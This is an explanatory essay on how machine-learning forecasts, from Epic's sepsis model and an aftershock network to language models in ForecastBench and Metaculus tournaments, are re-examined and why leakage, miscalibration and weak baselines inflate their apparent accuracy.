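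The 60% figure overstates the model's performance because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, whom the model can't score reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the same thresholds caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The AUC for sepsis in the next 12 hours was also lower, at 0.75 to 0.85, when calculated from individual scores instead of whole visits. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number without making any alert more accurate.

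The comparison between the two versions probably makes the second look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and only the second version was sending alerts. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They also reran the test using only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, so its predictions did not merely reflect doctors' existing suspicions.

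For the second version, Epic had changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the inputs, and all four health systems had tuned it on their own patients. The study can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the better performance, or how the model would do at a hospital that skips the tuning. It also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

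Some sepsis models that do use deep learning may be better. Wong and colleagues note that the reported performance of one, COMPOSER, has generally been higher than that of Epic's second version. But those results come from other patients, and published AUCs depend on how each study defines sepsis and counts predictions, so they don't establish which model is better. That would require testing the models on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's two versions.

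### Good averages at the second hospital

A model can also perform well on average at a new hospital and still fail many of the patients there. Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues found that the models with the best average performance at one hospital could be the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. Across all their data, which also included tissue images and hate speech, the share ranged from 6% to 75%. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science describes their paper for the December 2025 NeurIPS conference in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

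It may seem impossible for a model to be best on average and worst for three-quarters of patients, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients:

| | Accuracy on 750 patients | Accuracy on the other 250 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 87.5% |

Model A performs better on average because it has a large lead among a quarter of the patients, perhaps those for whom a shortcut still works. Model B is better for the other 75%, but in this example only by two points. The size of the loss matters as much as the share of patients affected, so "worst for 75% of patients" need not mean dangerous for 75% of patients.

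The finding challenges a common rule of thumb, "accuracy on the line", which holds that the order of models from best to worst stays the same in a new setting. If that were always true, a hospital could buy whichever model did best elsewhere. To find exceptions, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ran them in a second. His algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for cases in the second setting that the models that did better in the first tended to get wrong. Unlike group DRO, which needs someone to define the groups beforehand, OODSelect can find a failing group that nobody has thought of.

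Searching for failures across thousands of models and many patients will turn up some groups in which the order of the models reverses only by chance. The researchers partly addressed this by separating out examples that were simply hard to classify. A stricter check is to test whether the order also reverses among models that were not used to select the group.

The results are easier to act on when the group has a medical description. The chest X-ray models that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital can find such patients in its own records and compare models on them before choosing one, but it needs enough of them. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC of the network trained on both sites could only be placed between 0.745 and 0.885, even for all patients together.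 Dividing those cases into groups would leave only a handful in each.

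## Forecasts re-examined after publication or failure

Hospitals can test a medical model on their own patients before relying on it. For published forecasts of earthquakes, wars, epidemics and house prices, the hardest test often comes later, when another researcher reruns the analysis or the forecasts fail in public. The main causes of these failures are leakage, spurious cues, and changes in the world that make a sound cue unreliable. Some forecasts hold up when re-examined but are no better than those of a much simpler model, as with a neural network for aftershocks.

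### A deep network for aftershock locations

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a neural network in *Nature* that forecast where aftershocks of a large earthquake would occur. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells. For each cell, the network took estimates of how the earthquake had changed the stress in the crust and returned the probability of at least one aftershock there. Its AUC on test data was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the classic physical measure, Coulomb failure stress, according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019).

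The network had 12 inputs and six layers of 50 units, for a total of 13,451 weights and constants. Six inputs were the sizes of the stress changes in different directions. The other six were the same numbers with a minus sign, so they added no information.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced all this with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit:

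P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁·log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the six stress sizes, and β₀ and β₁ are the only fitted numbers. This model's AUC was 0.85, the same as the deep network's. Members of the Harvard team had reported AUCs of about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017, so the network had a large advantage only over Coulomb stress.

Another logistic regression did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86, and needed no stress estimates. It used the distance r from the cell to the rupture and the average slip d of the fault, both in metres:

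log-odds = 10.18 − 2.32·log₁₀ r + 1.16·log₁₀ d

The probability falls to 50% about 24 km from the rupture with 1 metre of slip, and at about 77 km with 10 metres. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains that seismologists already knew aftershocks thin out with distance. The deep network also treated each cell as a separate case, which discarded the spatial patterns that deep networks are good at finding in images.

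A planner should not have taken either model's probabilities literally. Among cells that the deep network or the stress-based regression gave at least a 50% chance of an aftershock, only 5.4% had one, so the average probability for these cells was at least nine times too high. This is probably because the training data had equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, although most cells have none. AUC doesn't detect this error because it only measures how well a model ranks cells.

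Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, made the more serious accusation of leakage in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), noting that the network's AUC was much higher on test data than on training data. His re-analysis, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, identified a possible leak in how the researchers had divided the data. He also got similar results with 1,500 rows of training data instead of 4.7 million.

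*Nature* declined to correct the paper, saying its authors were mainly using machine learning to gain insight into the natural world. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade replied that they were earthquake scientists and had achieved that goal, while their critics had not.

Shah's evidence justifies checking how the data were divided, but it doesn't prove that leakage produced the result, because the test earthquakes may have been easier to forecast. A model with two fitted parameters, which can't memorise individual cells, also had the same AUC, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the network's score.

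Meade replied in print to Mignan and Broccardo that the original paper had already described how a simpler model could closely approximate the network. He was right. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *deep learning of aftershock patterns*, reports that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. But the abstract also attributes improved forecasts to machine learning, although the simple measures from 2017 had already achieved that improvement.

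### Weak baselines in earthquake forecasting

The aftershock paper compared its network with an established method, but many earthquake-prediction papers include no comparison. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, reviewed 77 papers and found that nearly all claimed positive results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Most of these baselines were other machine-learning methods using the same data, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own network. Other papers compared their networks with randomised data or with a Poisson model, in which earthquakes occur independently. Real earthquakes cluster, so a network can beat such a baseline just by learning that one earthquake makes another more likely.

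*EarthquakeNPP* (2024) criticises an earlier benchmark of neural earthquake models for omitting a stronger baseline, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which each earthquake can trigger others. The benchmark also left out the largest earthquake sequence in its region and had data leakage because its training and test periods were not in chronological order.

In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Igilik (2026) revised his own earlier preprint on a neural network that forecasts weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The network had a separate term for each map cell, so it could learn that some places are always more active. Once the linear comparison model also had such terms, the network's advantage shrank to 3.4% and was not statistically significant. That gain came from a single week in a single cell, out of 4,420 scored cases,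 and without it the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

The same study found severe overconfidence in the standard model. During the test period, six cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes. An ETAS forecast that used a Poisson distribution for the weekly counts gave an expected number of only 0.72. If that forecast were right, a shortfall this large would have a probability of about one in 11,000. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so it gives bursts of activity a low probability. Adding one parameter that allows a larger variance raised the expected number to 4.45, which is consistent with the six observed. The Poisson forecasts also failed a later test on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, while most of the forecasts with the extra parameter passed.

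For anyone preparing for a busy week, that parameter mattered more than the choice between a network and a linear model. Six events are too few to measure the error precisely, but the later test makes it less likely that the first result was luck.

### Civil war forecasts and leakage

Several political scientists reported that machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression did. The models were random forests and boosted decision trees, which combine many decision trees, not neural networks. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 studies that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete data and code. Four of the 12 had errors, and they were the only four that had claimed a clear advantage for complex models.

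All the errors were forms of leakage. One study filled in missing values in its training and test data together. Suppose a country's income is missing from a test case in which war broke out. The filling procedure uses the outcome along with the other data, and because countries at war tend to be poor, it fills in a low income. The forecasting model then uses that low income to predict the war. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2021 draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, reports that over 95% of the values in this study's test data were missing.

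Two more studies trained and tested their models on the first study's filled-in training data, so they repeated its error while seeming to confirm its result. The fourth study's inputs included civil war records from other data sets, which largely contain the outcome being predicted.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the study that had used records of other wars, no corrected model beat the simple rule that each country will stay at war or at peace, as it was the year before.

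These four studies gave no good evidence that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, but this doesn't prove that complex models can't predict them. Leakage raised the scores of both simple and complex models, but complex models can fit more of the false patterns it creates. The same could happen with a neural network.

Another of the 12 studies had a separate problem, a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Its preferred model had an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's advantage over the alternatives was not statistically significant. Nine of the 12 studies gave no significance tests or measures of uncertainty when comparing models.

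### Types of leakage and how many papers have it

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from other fields and found leakage affecting at least 294 papers in 17 fields. They sort it into eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The researcher tests the model on the cases used to train it |
| Joint preparation of the data | The researcher fills in missing training and test values together |
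| Joint choice of inputs | The researcher uses the test cases when deciding which inputs to keep |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate inputs | The model predicts a war from another record of that war |
| Temporal leakage | The test cases come from before some of the training cases |
| Dependent cases | Images of one patient's tissue appear in both sets |
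| Unrepresentative test data | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases |

Choosing inputs using both the training and test cases can inflate test accuracy, even if the final model is trained only on the training cases. Suppose a researcher has 20 past events and 1,000 random yes-or-no cues. About 21 cues will match at least 15 of the 20 outcomes by luck. If the researcher keeps those cues and then sets aside half of the events for testing, the cues will on average be right at least 75% of the time on the test events, but only half the time on new events.

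The last row of the table uses a broad definition of leakage, which covers more than information a real forecaster wouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network because tests on one hospital's images don't support claims about other hospitals. But a doctor at the original hospital would have had the same misleading cue when making a real prediction.

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain a running list of papers affected by leakage, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024, it had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list grows whenever someone publishes another critical review, so its growth doesn't show that leakage became more common.

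### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which was not a neural network, overpredicted flu by a factor of 2 in 2013. Its original version was a regression with one input, the share of searches that used a selected set of terms. Google chose those terms by testing about 50 million candidates against official flu figures.

David Lazer and colleagues re-examined Google Flu Trends in *Science* in 2014. They noted that Google had chosen among millions of search terms using only 1,152 data points, which meant that many terms would match the flu figures by chance or because they followed the same seasons. Google had removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also a winter activity. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the original system was still partly detecting winter. It missed the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, which began outside the usual season.

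That failure is consistent with reliance on a spurious cue, the season. Winter had predicted flu in the training data, but in 2009 flu spread outside winter. Testing on another ordinary flu season would not have exposed the problem, because flu would again have coincided with winter.

The later errors look more like the result of changes in how people searched. From August 2011, the system overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, even though Google had revised it after the pandemic. Meanwhile, Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses for symptoms, which could lead people to search for flu terms more often without being ill. CSET adds that news coverage also changed what people searched for.

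A simple baseline would have exposed the errors much sooner. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from official flu reports a few weeks old gave better estimates than Google's system. Combining the two did better still, so the search data contained useful information. The mistake was to rely on it without regularly correcting the estimates against official figures.

Forecasts can also change the world they describe. CSET gives the example of an early model of COVID-19 deaths, partly based on machine learning, whose predictions repeatedly failed to match what happened. Governments kept changing their policies, which changed how many people were infected and how many were tested. Someone who re-examines such a forecast can't tell from the death count alone whether the model was wrong or people had acted to avoid what it predicted.

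### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. It had just written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

It is unclear how much a neural network contributed to the failure of Zillow's home-buying business. In June 2021, Zillow moved the Zestimate, its public estimate of a house's value, to a neural network, and it used the Zestimate as an opening offer for some houses. But the business also depended on forecasting what a house would sell for several months later, and on managers' decisions about how many houses to buy. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

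Even a model with no average error can lose money in this business, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the model's estimates are centred on the true value of each house, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $20,000. The company offers exactly what the model estimates, and owners, who know what their houses are worth, accept only offers above that value. The company then buys half the houses, and overpays by an average of

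$20,000 × √(2/π) ≈ $16,000

A test on all houses would show no bias, but the company buys a selected group of houses for which the model's estimates were too high.

A falling market makes this worse because the company buys the most houses when it overestimates their value the most. If prices drop by $20,000 before the model adjusts, owners accept 84% of the offers instead of 50%, and the average overpayment rises to about $26,000. The total overpayment per 100 offers goes from about $0.8 million to $2.2 million.

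Real companies protect themselves by charging fees and offering less than their estimate, and some owners accept a low price for a quick sale, so the example doesn't show how much of Zillow's loss came from selection. It does show that a buyer shouldn't judge the estimates by their accuracy on all houses. Zillow needed to measure the error on houses whose owners had accepted its offers, and to keep measuring it as the market changed.

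### Wildfires in another climate

Researchers also use machine learning to estimate how much climate change has altered the risk of a disaster. They train a model on observed conditions, then apply it to the same days with the temperature changed to represent another climate. Nobody can observe the outcomes in that other climate, so ordinary tests can't check the model's predictions for it, which are the most important part of the estimate.

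In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) re-examined this method using 17,910 days of California wildfires from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of those days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained five models, none of them a neural network. Three used decision trees and two were forms of logistic regression.

The models had similar AUCs, between 0.86 and 0.89. But on 42% of the days with extreme fire growth, they gave conflicting estimates of whether warming since pre-industrial times had raised or lowered the risk. Averaged over all the fire days, every model estimated an increase in risk, ranging from 22% to 40%. This is another example of underspecification. In a court case about a single fire, each side could choose the model that supports its argument.

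Chou and colleagues simulated 1,500 data sets with a known effect of warming to test which scores correlate with error in the estimated effect. AUC and the Brier skill score, which compares a model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast, correlated only weakly to moderately with the error (−0.26 and −0.46). The gap between the average forecast probability and the observed frequency had a correlation of 0.87 with it.

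A model with a good AUC can still misjudge the effect of warming. Suppose extreme growth occurs on 2% of fire days now and would have occurred on 1.6% in the cooler climate, so warming raised the risk by a quarter. A model that overestimates every probability by a quarter has the same AUC as if it were right, but it gives 2% for the cooler climate. That matches the actual rate now, so warming seems to have had no effect.

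The models transferred well to the cooler pre-industrial climate but did worse in a very hot scenario for the end of this century. The average gap between forecast and true frequency rose from 0.08 to 0.68 percentage points, and even this measure then correlated only weakly (0.23) with the error in the estimated effect. The hot scenario was much less like the training data. A classifier could distinguish its days from observed ones with about 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for the pre-industrial scenario.

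The observed data showed a similar problem, with a gap about 35 times as large on the hottest days as on the coolest. Part of this increase may arise only because extreme growth is more common in hot weather, which allows larger absolute errors. The simulations also took their true probabilities from the same five models, so they can't reveal mistakes that all five share about how fires behave in a hotter climate.

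### Why known failures are a biased sample

Kapoor and Narayanan found the four leaks in the civil war studies by reading the code; none was apparent from the papers. Three other studies that met their criteria were published without complete data and code, so nobody could check them in the same way. Researchers who share their data and code are therefore more likely to have their errors exposed, even if they make fewer.

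The known cases also skew toward prominent failures, because few people re-examine an obscure forecast and a successful one rarely becomes a case study. The aftershock network attracted critics after it had appeared in *Nature* and in newspapers around the world. Zillow was a listed company and had to report its losses, whereas a private lender could quietly replace a bad model.

The count of 648 papers cannot be used to calculate an error rate for machine-learning forecasts in general, because the Princeton list includes only reviews that found errors. Many of its entries also don't give the number of papers examined. Where they do, the share with problems varies widely, from 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. Reviewers may also have chosen fields where they already suspected trouble.

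Famous cases may make failure look more common than it is, while missing code and unpublished losses hide other failures. A risk assessor can therefore use the known cases to decide what to check in a new forecast, but not to estimate how often forecasts fail.

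## Language models forecasting events that have not yet happened

Live tournaments avoid this bias, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score every forecast. Large language models have competed in them since 2024. By late 2026, the best systems had about the same average score as expert human forecasters. Average scores are weaker evidence of how well the systems estimate the very low probabilities that matter for disasters.

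### How a language model makes a forecast

Each question comes with a rule for deciding the answer. One question from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, was whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. A program searches for recent news and sends the model a summary with the question. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots this way, all with the same prompt. The prompt requires the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, before giving a probability.

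Stronger systems add more steps. Cassi AI's system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Other systems combine repeated answers by a fixed rule, and the choice of rule affects how extreme the forecast is. For example, answers of 60%, 90% and 95% have a mean of 82% but a median of 90%.

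Some developers also train the model on questions whose answers are now known. The model gives a probability and receives a reward based on the outcome, and training adjusts its weights to increase future rewards. If the reward depended only on being on the right side of 50%, a forecast of 100% would receive the same reward as one of 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a proper score such as the Brier score discourages such exaggeration. It doesn't prevent memorisation, though, so many passes over a small set of questions could still produce overconfidence, as fine-tuning did in the tests on science questions.

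### Why tests on past questions can leak

Questions about the future are the cleanest test because their outcomes can't leak to the model, but they take months to resolve. Developers therefore often test models on past events instead, because they can score these back-tests, or hindcasts, immediately.

When a model is back-tested on past events, search results can leak the outcome. A news page with an old date may include a later update, and even a sidebar headline can reveal who won an election. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore gives models an archive limited by publication date. Limiting it by event date would not be enough, because a GDP estimate may be published after the quarter it covers has ended.

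Outcomes can also leak through the model itself, which may have learned them in training. No archive can remove that knowledge, so the forecast date has to come after the model's training data ends. Even then, newer models may have an advantage. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, back-tested models whose training data ended between June 2025 and May 2026. A sample of Claude Opus 5's searches showed no sign that the model had learned the outcomes. But the company couldn't rule out that the model searched better than older models because it had learned more about the news of spring 2026.

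*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported accuracy indistinguishable from that of the best human forecasters on versions of an existing benchmark. In the latest live comparison at the time, Metaculus's experts were still far ahead of its bots. That gap is a good reason to wait for live results before believing a claim of parity, though it doesn't prove that the benchmark result came from leakage, because the systems and questions were different.

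### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench creates its "dataset" questions by applying templates to sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. It takes its "market" questions from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

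Language models' forecasts have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best model's Brier score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, leaving it 0.017 behind the superforecasters. FRI projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

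In July 2026, FRI reported that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system ranked highest among these, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

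A high p-value shows that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, scoring 69.3 on the Brier Index (a Brier score of roughly 0.094), according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod's own system ranked fourth, with 67.7 (roughly 0.104). The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and, as Epoch AI notes, an uninformed guess scores 50.

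Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI last collected human forecasts in 2024. The latest models answered entirely different questions, so FRI has to adjust everyone's scores for difficulty, and any error in the adjustment becomes an error in the ranking. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), also from Good Judgment, adds that early leads can fade. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by April. On market questions that spring, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.039 and the best AI system's was 0.059.

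Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues that, with many systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. This is a strong objection to a claim about one system, but luck is a less likely explanation for 17 systems passing it, even though some came from the same developer.

A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), pointed out that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models, though less so to Cassi's system, which combines several. FRI acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

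### Experts against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus avoids having to adjust for question difficulty by giving people and bots the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, then compared the team's combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

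On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome only 82% as much probability as the humans did. The averages below draw on Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* for the earlier seasons and on Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, for the latest:

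| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value of 0.935) |

The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be noise. It is less certain that they have fully caught up, because the summer result is compatible with either side leading by several points.

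Individually, nine of the ten human Pros also beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, since luck can affect the order more when many individuals are ranked.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

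A Cup has only about 50 questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner is probably lucky as well as good. Preseen dropped out of the top five the season after it came third. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best. But three AI systems in the top five, soon after near-parity with the Pros, would be unlikely if the systems weren't good.

AI systems can also be cheaper and faster than human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost $10,000 or more and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It argues that people often use judgment as a substitute for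 research they don't have time to do, whereas an AI system can do the research. Mantic, another startup, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### Average scores and calibration

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that an overconfident forecaster can still get a good Brier score if it is good at telling events from non-events. Suppose a system answers every question with either 1% or 99% and is on the right side 93% of the time for both answers. Its Brier score is 0.069, which would look excellent on most benchmarks. But 7% of the events it gives a 1% chance happen, seven times as many as it forecast. Replacing its answers with 7% and 93% would improve the score only to 0.065, although the correction would matter far more to someone planning for those events than the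 small change in score suggests.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes this fault more. If the Pros give an event 90% and the bots give it 99%, the bots score 9.5 points more than the Pros when it happens and 230 fewer when it doesn't. The bots outscore the Pros on average only if such events happen more than 96% of the time.

An overconfident team would therefore tend to win many questions narrowly and lose a few heavily. In spring 2026 the bots' results were closer to the reverse. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This is only weak evidence that the bot team was not the more overconfident side, because the 99 questions include numerical ones on which the bots did relatively well. The result is also for ten bots combined, so one bot can still be badly overconfident. Telling the Future lists excessive confidence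 in their own reasoning among the flaws of current systems.

Longer reasoning may improve a model's average score. In Metaculus's comparison of its own bots, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with high reasoning and 6.5 at its ordinary setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap for both models. Even if the gains are real, they could come from better discrimination, better calibration or both, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning makes forecasts more extreme.

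### Market prices and the status quo

ForecastBench supplies the current market price with its market questions, so an entrant can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how well copying does, using the scores of 527 entries as of 11 August 2026. Among the entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

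A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, for people as well as models. The models didn't necessarily copy the market price, though, since copying it exactly would have given most of them a better score.

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. It does if a mixture of the two is more accurate than the price alone. In the self-published paper *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found that leading models added almost no information across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models added no more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that comparison uses only one round.

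*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that language models slightly improved an external forecast on 4,974 questions. The external forecast, recalibrated on earlier questions, had a Brier score of 0.0757 (lower is better), compared with 0.0946 for the best language model. Combining the sources, with a weight chosen for each, improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% over the external forecast alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

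Trading profits suggest that some AI systems forecast better than the market, at least on questions they choose. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had grown by 6% since June, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second figure is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and reporters tend to write about winners. The records of all AI traders, including those who lost money, would be much better evidence.

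Another possible shortcut is to forecast that nothing will change. Metaculus's prompt recommends leaning this way, on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly. In FutureSearch's back-test, most of Claude Opus 5's wins came from correctly forecasting that something wouldn't happen before a deadline. The company treats this as a sign of research skill, and it may be, but if only 10% of such questions resolve yes, a program that always answers 10% without reading them gets a Brier score of 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with the base rate for the same group of questions, which shows whether the model learned anything from the question itself.

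Favouring the status quo is sensible on most questions, and good human forecasters do it too, but it fails when change is faster than history suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that AI progress is such a case. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. A single miss at 5% proves little, and although repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, they are closer to one error than to many if they all came from the same mistaken assumption about the pace of progress.

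### Changing the question

Tournaments usually pose each question in one form, so their scores don't show whether a different wording would have changed the answer. Consistency tests check this by comparing a model's probabilities for related questions. In the simplest version, the model estimates the probability of an event and of its negation. If it gives 60% to a flood and 50% to no flood, the probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong.

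Such a fault barely affects the average score. Converting the second answer into a 50% chance of a flood gives forecasts of 60% and 50%. Their average Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than that of a single 55% forecast, whether or not the flood occurs. Scoring rules can also hide the fault completely. On questions with several possible outcomes, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training forecasting systems, sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1 before scoring them.

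Consistency tests can be run before the outcome is known, so they work even for disasters that may not happen for a century. But a model can pass them and still forecast inaccurately. If it gives a flood a 1% chance and no flood a 99% chance, its forecasts are consistent even if the true chance of a flood is 20%.

Conditional questions are a harder test. The probability of a market crash should satisfy

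P(crash) = P(crash | A wins) × P(A wins) + P(crash | A loses) × P(A loses)

A model could forecast elections and crashes well but still be wrong about how one affects the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. FRI's experts expected gradual improvement but thought systems in late 2026 were still behind top superforecasters. They also reported that a model asked to forecast as if it believed AI would advance quickly raised all its estimates about AI, without working out what that belief implied for each question.

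The systems are less sensitive to some other changes. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that any differences in their scores could have been noise. This is mild evidence that results don't depend on one news supplier, although bots with similar average scores can still give different answers to individual questions.

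### Rare disasters

Some tournament questions are about disasters. One question in the Cup that an AI system won was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship. But organisers need questions that resolve within months and have uncertain answers, so few of them are about events with a 1% chance, and almost none of those resolve yes.

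Suppose a tournament includes five unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 1%. One team forecasts 1% for each and another forecasts 0.1%. There is a 95% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second team then scores 0.9 points more than the first on each question, despite understating the risk tenfold. If one disaster happens, the second team scores 230 points less than the first on that question. The scoring rule favors accurate forecasts on average, but most tournaments end too soon for their results to reflect that average.

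Some benchmarks also limit the penalty for confident errors. *Forecast-Dojo* treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when it calculates log loss, so a system that gives one in a million to an event that then happens receives the same penalty as one that gave it one in a thousand.

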